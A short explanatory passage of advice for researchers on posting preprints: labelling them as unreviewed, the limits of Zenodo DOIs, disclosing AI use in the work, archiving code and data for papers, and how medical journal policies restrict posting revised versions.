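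Preprints should also be clearly labelled as unreviewed. *Ten recommended practices for managing preprints in generalist and institutional repositories* recommends that archives mark preprints clearly on the page and in the metadata. Authors can also add "Preprint, not peer reviewed" to the first page, since a PDF often circulates without its web page. NeurIPS's template has a "preprint" setting for this purpose, and authors who use the template for a public copy must choose it over the "final" setting. They also shouldn't write "Under review at NeurIPS", because anyone can submit a paper and submission isn't evidence of quality. Anyone can get a Zenodo DOI too, so a CV or press release should not present one as proof of review.

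Anyone who used AI for a substantial part of the work should say so in the Zenodo description. They should also specify which parts it affected, as *What is your usage policy for generative AI for depositors?* suggests. ICLR now requires an AI use statement in every submission. The Publication Plan's *ICMJE Recommendations 2026 update* (2026) reports that ICMJE has added a section on AI use by authors, editors and reviewers.

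Authors should archive their code and data before citing them in the paper. ICML doesn't publish supplementary files with the final version, so authors who want to refer to code or data in that version must supply an archival link. For a safety experiment, the deposit should include the scoring script and, if they are safe to release, the model's answers.

Authors who hope to publish in a medical journal should read its policy before they post revisions. ICMJE tells authors not to post the published article, or any version revised in response to the journal's reviews, on a preprint archive. arXiv accepts both, subject to copyright. An AI safety team writing about medical chatbots may therefore have to leave an uncorrected preprint online until the journal's version appears, and can then add a link to it.
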